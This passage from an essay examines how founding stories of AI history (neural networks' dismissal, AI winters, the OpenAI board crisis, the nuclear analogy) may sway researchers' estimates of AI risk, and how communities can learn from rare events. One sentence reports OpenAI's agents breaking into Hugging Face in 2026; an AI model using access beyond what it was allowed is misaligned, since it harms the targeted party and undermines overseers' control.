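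Field also included a small experiment, which randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings and measured their beliefs before and after. The readings were an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a vivid forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a passage from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and an ordinary news article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly overall, but Field could not show that any of the readings had made a difference.

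That result is weak evidence that stories don't matter. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, much like Gilovich's. The readings differed in their arguments and tone as well as in any history they contained. Joy's full essay discusses the scientists who built the atomic bomb, but none of the readings was meant to test a story about AI's past.

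A public talk had a larger effect on newcomers than on people who already knew the subject well. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Estimates rose for 60% of those who had known a little about the subject and for 22% of those who had known a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

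There was no comparison group, and people who attend a talk with that title are not typical. Some may have felt they ought to report more worry afterwards. The talk also consisted mostly of arguments, so it is weak evidence about stories in particular. But the results fit Ghilani and colleagues' finding that people who know less are easier to influence. AI researchers can be experts on neural networks and still be newcomers to the debate about extinction, so their technical expertise may not protect them from a misleading story about it.

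### Which came first?

Suppose a survey found that researchers who often tell the story of how experts dismissed neural networks also worry more about extinction. They might have learned from the story to distrust experts' reassurances. Or they might already have been worried and used the story to answer people who said most experts disagreed with them. Or something else, such as their training or temperament, might have led them both to tell the story and to worry.

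This last possibility could easily mislead a researcher. In an invented example, 80 of 100 theorists and 20 of 100 engineers tell the story. The share who are worried is 60% among theorists and 10% among engineers, and within each profession it is the same for those who tell the story and those who don't.

| | Tell the story | Worried among them | Do not tell it | Worried among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
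| Theorists | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Engineers | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| Everyone | 100 | 50 | 100 | 20 |

Overall, people who tell the story are two and a half times as likely to be worried, although the story has no effect on anyone. A researcher who knew each person's profession could discover the lack of effect by comparing theorists with theorists and engineers with engineers. But researchers can't be sure they have measured every relevant difference.

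Training could plausibly have this effect in the adversarial collaboration, because superforecasters practise starting from base rates, which favours a picture of slow change. Temperament is another possibility. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the sceptics met deadlines more reliably and spent more time on each question, and thought they might be more conscientious. Early reviewers of the report guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. The project did not measure personality, so these are impressions.

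Some evidence, including the behaviour of Congress over the Gulf War, suggests that people choose stories to fit their judgements. People who share a history can also reach opposite conclusions about danger, as Hinton and LeCun have. The experiments provide evidence that stories influence judgements too, but the effects are mostly modest and come from studies of foreign policy. On present evidence, it is reasonable to think that founding narratives have a small direct effect on researchers' estimates of AI risk, mainly among those who have not thought much about the subject.

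Founding stories could have a larger indirect effect by influencing whom people trust. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people would see a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of important new information. If newcomers learn from a founding narrative which experts to believe, the narrative could affect their risk estimates for years, even if it never comes up in an argument about extinction.

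### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have randomly given AI researchers different accounts of an episode in AI's history and then measured their judgements of risk, though such a study would not be especially difficult to run. Field's experiment is the closest, but it did not vary the history.

Researchers could write three true texts of equal length. The first would describe the experts who wrongly dismissed neural networks before 2012. The second would describe the pioneers who wrongly expected machines to do all human work by about 1980. The third would tell the history of relational databases, which has no obvious lesson about AI risk. The two AI stories should shift readers' judgements of risk in opposite directions. This would avoid a weakness in Ghilani and colleagues' Kosovo experiment, where both versions blamed the referendum for at least some of the violence.

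Participants would estimate the chance of human-level AI by 2050 and, separately, the chance that such a machine would cause a catastrophe if built. If the story of the failed forecasts lowered the second estimate as well as the first, participants would be drawing a conclusion the history does not support. The researchers should collect the first answers several weeks before the reading, present the reading as a separate study so that participants do not guess its purpose, and ask again a month later to see whether any change lasts. They should also record each participant's prior knowledge of AI risk and confidence in their estimates, because confidence rose at the Harvard talk even among people whose estimates stayed the same.

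A rise from 0.1% to 1% is a tenfold change in someone's judgement, but in a simple average of percentage-point changes it would count for less than a rise from 20% to 22%. Comparing odds on a logarithmic scale would solve this problem.

The experiment would need about 390 people for each text to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, slightly smaller than the one Ghilani and colleagues found among less informed people. Comparing each person's earlier and later answers would reduce this number. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.7, about 200 people for each text would be enough, or 600 altogether. At Field's response rate of 10%, recruiting them would take at least 6,000 invitations. Katja Grace and colleagues obtained answers from 2,778 AI researchers for a survey in 2023, so 600 participants is within reach.

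Even a well-run experiment might underestimate the influence of founding narratives. Most AI researchers have already heard that experts dismissed neural networks, so reading about it again may change little. Ten minutes of reading also cannot reproduce the effect of years among colleagues who tell the same stories. A university could run a more realistic test by randomly assigning new students to sections of an introductory AI course that teach the same methods but different episodes of the field's history. These students would know less at the start and would hear the stories from someone they trust. They could answer the same questions about risk at the end of term and again a few years later.

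## How can a community learn from its past without being misled by it?

Teachers choosing which episodes to tell new students can't wait years for the results of such an experiment. Airlines and nuclear power stations have a similar problem, because the events they most need to understand have happened to them once or never. Their ways of coping are useful to AI researchers, who argue from two AI winters and a single boardroom crisis.

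### Samples of one or fewer

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations turn infrequent events into interpretations of history. Members need to agree on an interpretation to act together, but the interpretation also needs to be correct. People can mistake agreement for accuracy because agreement is easier to see. By 1976 most AI researchers agreed that neural networks had failed, but a newcomer could have learned very little from that agreement about whether the networks would ever work.

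People's existing beliefs can also strongly influence what they learn from a rare event. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, an essay in *Organization Science*, lists wishful thinking, biased probability estimates and reliance on prior beliefs among the usual reactions. People also notice so many peculiarities in a rare event that they may doubt it has any general lesson.

March and colleagues suggest two remedies. An organisation can learn more from the event itself, or it can also consider events that nearly happened or that it only imagines.

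Beck and Plowman (2009), in *Experiencing Rare and Unusual Events Richly*, explain how the first remedy works. People ask what the event means while it is still going on, collect interpretations from colleagues at different levels, and bring into the open the different outcomes those colleagues wanted. The result may be a "mosaic of conflicting lessons", in March and colleagues' phrase. Beck and Plowman's example is the space shuttle *Columbia*, which was hit on the wing by a piece of insulating foam during launch in January 2003. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage, but senior managers did not pursue them, and seven astronauts died when the shuttle broke up on its return. Beck and Plowman argue that middle managers, who hear from both engineers and executives, could have kept the engineers' interpretation alive. They chose the disaster to illustrate their model, so it does not test whether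 the model is right.

More observers help less if they have already compared notes, as Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati had before they testified about Sam Altman.

#### Events that nearly happened

Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes near accidents as events that did no harm but could have under slightly different circumstances. American pilots can report them in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA manages. After a crash, the system's analysts search its database for near accidents in similar conditions, so they don't have to reason from the crash alone. They can also find dangers before anyone dies. For example, they noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind a Boeing 757, even when following at the prescribed distance. But the finding did not reach the right people at the Federal Aviation Administration,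 which acted only after several accidents.

Near misses can help show whether a clean record is due to safety or luck. Suppose an airline has had thirty near collisions in ten years and no crashes. If one near collision in ten normally ends in a crash, thirty should have caused about three. The chance of avoiding a crash every time was 0.9³⁰, or 4%, so the airline has been lucky and its clean record is a poor guide to its safety. If only one in a hundred ends in a crash, that chance was 74%, and the record is unremarkable. Pilots can count near collisions, but somebody has to estimate how close each one came to disaster, and the conclusion depends heavily on that estimate.

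Most people underestimate risk after a near miss. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer after them. Before the Columbia disaster, foam had struck shuttles that landed safely, and NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and were more careful when they saw the same event as a disaster that almost happened. *Interpreting Near Misses*, an AIHA article for safety professionals, concludes that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

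After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, people could conclude either that AI agents are dangerous or that even a serious failure is far from catastrophic. AI companies could leave less room for such conflicting interpretations by deciding in advance which kinds of event they will report and investigate, as one proposal modelled on nuclear power and aviation recommends.

#### Histories that never happened

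*Near-Histories and Strategy Emergence* (2025) argues that plans that come to nothing can still matter, because people act in anticipation of them. The merger with Anthropic that OpenAI's directors discussed in November 2023 might be worth studying in this way. One could go further and study imagined histories, asking what would have happened if AI researchers had welcomed Paul Werbos's work on back-propagation in the 1970s, or if OpenAI's board had prepared its case against Altman properly.

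The alternative histories people imagine are a good guide to what they believe about causes. Someone who thinks the board lost because of money will imagine a well-prepared board losing too, while someone who blames the board's silence will imagine it winning. Neither can learn from the exercise who is right, because each has made up the ending. March and colleagues write that their methods do not guarantee valid knowledge, or even consistent agreement.

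### Known, unclear and presumed

*Thinking in Time* (1986), by the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May, proposes a procedure for officials tempted by a historical analogy. One of its cases began in 1976, when a soldier at Fort Dix died of swine flu. American health officials thought of the 1918 flu pandemic, which had killed tens of millions, and the government set out to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme that December after some of them developed a paralysing illness.

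Neustadt and May's first step is to write down what is known, what is unclear and what is presumed. The Field Grade Leader's *Thinking in Time*, a guide for military planners, quotes them calling this "nothing but an injunction to get the facts straight before acting". Officials then list how the present case resembles and differs from the past one before considering what to do. An outline that NASA published on the uses of history in decision-making follows much the same order.

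The table applies the procedure to a claim often made about AI, that this boom will end like the expert-systems boom.

| Step | Entries |
|---|---|
| Known | By 1989 the Digital Equipment Corporation needed 59 technical staff to maintain its rules and related software. Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986. Corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024. |
| Unclear | Will customers gain enough from AI to justify the spending? How much of the earlier decline was only a change of name? |
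| Presumed | Scarce skills and costly maintenance ended the earlier boom. Customers will be disappointed again. |
| Likenesses | Investors paid before the returns were clear. Sellers promised a great deal. American officials feared a foreign rival, Japan then and China now. |
| Differences | Engineers wrote an expert system's rules by hand, but language models learn from data. Expert systems served specialists, while hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. The present boom needs far more spending on chips and buildings. |

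The claim combines two predictions, that investors will lose money and that the technology will disappoint. The similarities are mostly about money and politics, while two of the three differences are about the technology and its users. The comparison therefore gives some reason to fear that AI companies' share prices will fall, but much less reason to expect AI to stop improving. The third difference, the scale of spending, would make a financial crash worse.

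The entries under "presumed" also suggest what to investigate. If a shortage of skills and the difficulty of maintenance ended the earlier boom, it would be most useful to know today whether ordinary companies can keep AI systems working without specialists they can't afford. Researchers could find out by surveying customers.

Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new information would change one's mind, as Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, had done when the government's advisers met about swine flu. Someone who expects another expert-systems bust might say they would reconsider if most business customers were spending more on AI after two years than at the start. Someone who can think of no such evidence probably did not draw their conclusion from the history.

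The procedure does not determine how much weight each similarity deserves, and people can fill in the table to get the answer they want. It may work best if two people who disagree fill in the table separately and compare their assumptions. People who know the steps may still not use them. *Operationalizing Learning from Rare Events* (Mahfouz, Labib and colleagues, 2019) cites NASA, BP and Toyota as organisations that failed to learn from their own disasters.

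### Do better analogies make better forecasts?

Neustadt and May worked from past cases, mostly with the benefit of hindsight. Kesten Green tested a related method in *Structured analogies in forecasting* (2004). Experts list as many analogies to a situation as they can, rate how similar each is, and match each analogy's outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new case. An administrator then derives the forecast from their answers, so an expert who has named the closest precedent and its outcome can't quietly ignore it.

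Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, used eight conflicts and asked experts to predict the decisions people would make in them.

| Forecasts | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Experts using unaided judgement | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

The unaided experts did little better than chance. Working together did not improve accuracy. This is a warning for communities that like to settle on an interpretation through discussion.

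The gain is smaller than it first looks. At these rates, an expert who forecast all eight conflicts would get between two and three right unaided and between three and four with the method. More than half of the structured forecasts were still wrong. The 60% figure covers only people with direct experience and several precedents in mind, who may know more about conflicts and might have done better than the others without any procedure. Eight conflicts are also a small sample of the situations people might want to forecast, however many experts consider them.

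AI would be a harder subject. The tests concerned decisions with a limited set of possible outcomes, but nobody can list all the ways advanced AI might turn out. Few researchers have directly experienced more than one AI bust, and nobody has experienced a machine that surpasses people at everything.

The choice of analogies can also determine the forecast before the procedure starts. Green and Armstrong later applied their method to what they called "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed" (*An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, 2013). The word "alarm" brings false alarms to mind more readily than warnings that proved correct. Someone who asked AI researchers for precedents to "AI alarmism" would probably get a different list from someone who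 asked about "early warnings of new dangers", and the two lists would produce different forecasts.

### The nuclear precedent

Proposals about catastrophic risk and international security most often compare AI with nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the first years after scientists discovered fission, the strategy of rival powers, international institutions, and the safety rules for nuclear power stations. Hatz argues that an analogy can be valuable even when the technologies differ greatly.

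One use of the past is to supply concepts. Under mutual assured destruction, neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this idea into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which no state tries to gain dominance through superintelligence because rivals could sabotage its data centres. Even readers who reject the proposal can use the older theory to explain their objections, for instance that a data centre may be easier to hide than a missile silo.

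In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it makes one country's lead permanent. But the plan had influential supporters in the United States, even though the country then held a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Hatz argues that this precedent makes it easier to discuss equally ambitious policies for AI, such as international control of the computing power needed to train the largest models.

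Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of weapon, while AI is useful almost everywhere. Software is also harder to detect and count than bombs, private companies lead AI development, and the technology changes quickly. No event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about AI's dangers. Many of these critics have in mind an international agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

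Hatz accepts the differences and replies that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. For example, advanced chips are physical, like uranium, and few suppliers make them, so governments could restrict them as they restrict uranium. But these controls might fail because chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and a trained model can leak as a computer file, which has no close nuclear parallel.

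Her reply is persuasive about concepts but less so about cautionary examples, which still need to resemble the present case in some way. The Baruch Plan's failure is a warning about AI only if the plan failed for a reason that still applies. Scholars have blamed Soviet suspicion, the start of the Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. With only one case, it is hard to tell which mattered most. A failed plan is also weak evidence that a similar one is feasible, even if it makes people more willing to discuss the idea.

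The works in the review disagree about some of the history too. Before anyone had built a bomb, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret. Katja Grace found that his efforts had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord emphasised that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its security, and concluded that AI developers should not delay safety work in the hope of keeping a long lead. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argued that secrecy can damage deliberation and trust. A community that remembered only one of these lessons would lose the benefit of studying the episode.

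Hatz's review describes how scholars use the nuclear analogy but doesn't test whether it led anyone to make better decisions. She included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, which would have excluded a paper that simply rejected the comparison. She does respond to such critics, and she acknowledges that historical events can't be rerun under different conditions. She also notes that scholars have moved from the 1940s to later treaties and agencies as AI has developed, and that the most relevant precedent may change faster than they can study it.

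### What a community would lose without its stories

A community that gave up its stories because of these problems would have few statistics to rely on instead, since there have been only two AI winters. *Learning From History* (2017), on the study of organisations, argues that vivid historical cases should be taken seriously as evidence even though they are not statistical. A case can show that something is possible and how it came about, though not how often it happens.

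A reader of a table of booms and busts would learn that the expert-systems boom ended badly. The story of the Digital Equipment Corporation's maintenance staff gives managers a practical warning about the cost of keeping such systems running. Most managers will also remember the story longer than a percentage.

Stories can also preserve the reasons for a rule. Levitt and March (1988) describe how organisations turn experience into routines, through which newcomers learn the lessons of history but not the history itself. A young researcher may learn never to promise human-level AI in a grant application without hearing what happened to those who did. The rule works well enough until circumstances change, and then someone who knows the reason for it can better judge whether it still applies.

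The pilots' reporting system uses vivid stories without depending on them. Its newsletter, *Callback*, prints excerpts from reports. In one, a pilot accelerating for take-off saw a shadow on the runway, cast by another aircraft landing just in front. The editors chose the report to draw attention to a danger that pilots knew about but overlooked. Readers remember the shadow, and analysts can search the database for similar cases. AI's founding narratives mostly lack such a database, so a listener can't easily check whether the remembered case is typical.

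### Keeping a record that can correct the story

Documents from the time have already corrected parts of the AI winter story, such as who sat on the 1984 panel and how independent the Lighthill report was. Outsiders have had less access to records of the OpenAI board crisis, and much of the evidence became public only because Elon Musk sued.

AI companies could deposit minutes, safety assessments and release decisions in an archive that opens after a fixed number of years, as governments do with state papers. A document released in 2046 would come too late to correct a story people act on in 2030, but if the records were published immediately, people would write them less frankly because they'd expect to be quoted.

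The aviation reporting system encourages frankness by separating learning from punishment. Reporting is voluntary, the system removes the names of people and airlines, and pilots who report a possible violation receive limited immunity from FAA penalties. Tamuz explains that people have a reason to keep quiet when organisations use the same information for both discipline and learning. However, analysts do not investigate reports independently, and because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports does not mean that flying has become more dangerous. Removing airlines' names also makes it impossible to identify a problem specific to one airline. Removing names would be less effective in an AI version, since only a few companies build the most capable systems and readers could often guess which one a report described.

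#### Asking the people who lost

Documents leave out a good deal, especially the views of people who lost an argument and moved to another field. Olazaran's interviews filled some of these gaps for the perceptron dispute, but he began too late to question Frank Rosenblatt. The losers may be bitter and, like the winners, may have reputations to defend, but they can often name documents and witnesses that the winners have no reason to mention.

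Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a format for this purpose, the "learning history", which the Society for Organizational Learning (SoL, 2022) describes as a tool for helping organisations learn from their own efforts to change. Participants usually tell the story in their own words in one column, and commentary and questions appear in another, so readers can see where the interpretation departs from what people said. A learning history of the OpenAI board crisis would include accounts from the dismissed chief executive, the defeated directors and the employees who signed the letter. They might still disagree, but a newcomer would read more than one version.

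#### Writing the forecast down

A written forecast with a date, a probability and a clear test of whether it came true is harder to revise than a memory of what one expected. "This boom will end like the last one" has none of these. A version with all three would be "Corporate investment in AI in 2030 will be less than half what it was in 2026; probability 40%". Forecasters can also record the historical precedent behind their forecast.

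The Brier score is a common way to mark such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. For the MATH question in the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' 9.3% gives a Brier score of (1 − 0.093)², or 0.82, and the specialists' 21.4% gives (1 − 0.214)², or 0.62. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One question is far too few to rank anybody, but over dozens of questions a community could find out whether people who reason from the AI winters forecast better than those who reason from the railways.

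Dated records could also help correct the selection bias in the story of neural networks' return. The organisers of a large conference could list the approaches that reviewers dismissed in a given year, and historians could check twenty years later how many had succeeded. Researchers would then have a base rate for the success of dismissed approaches.
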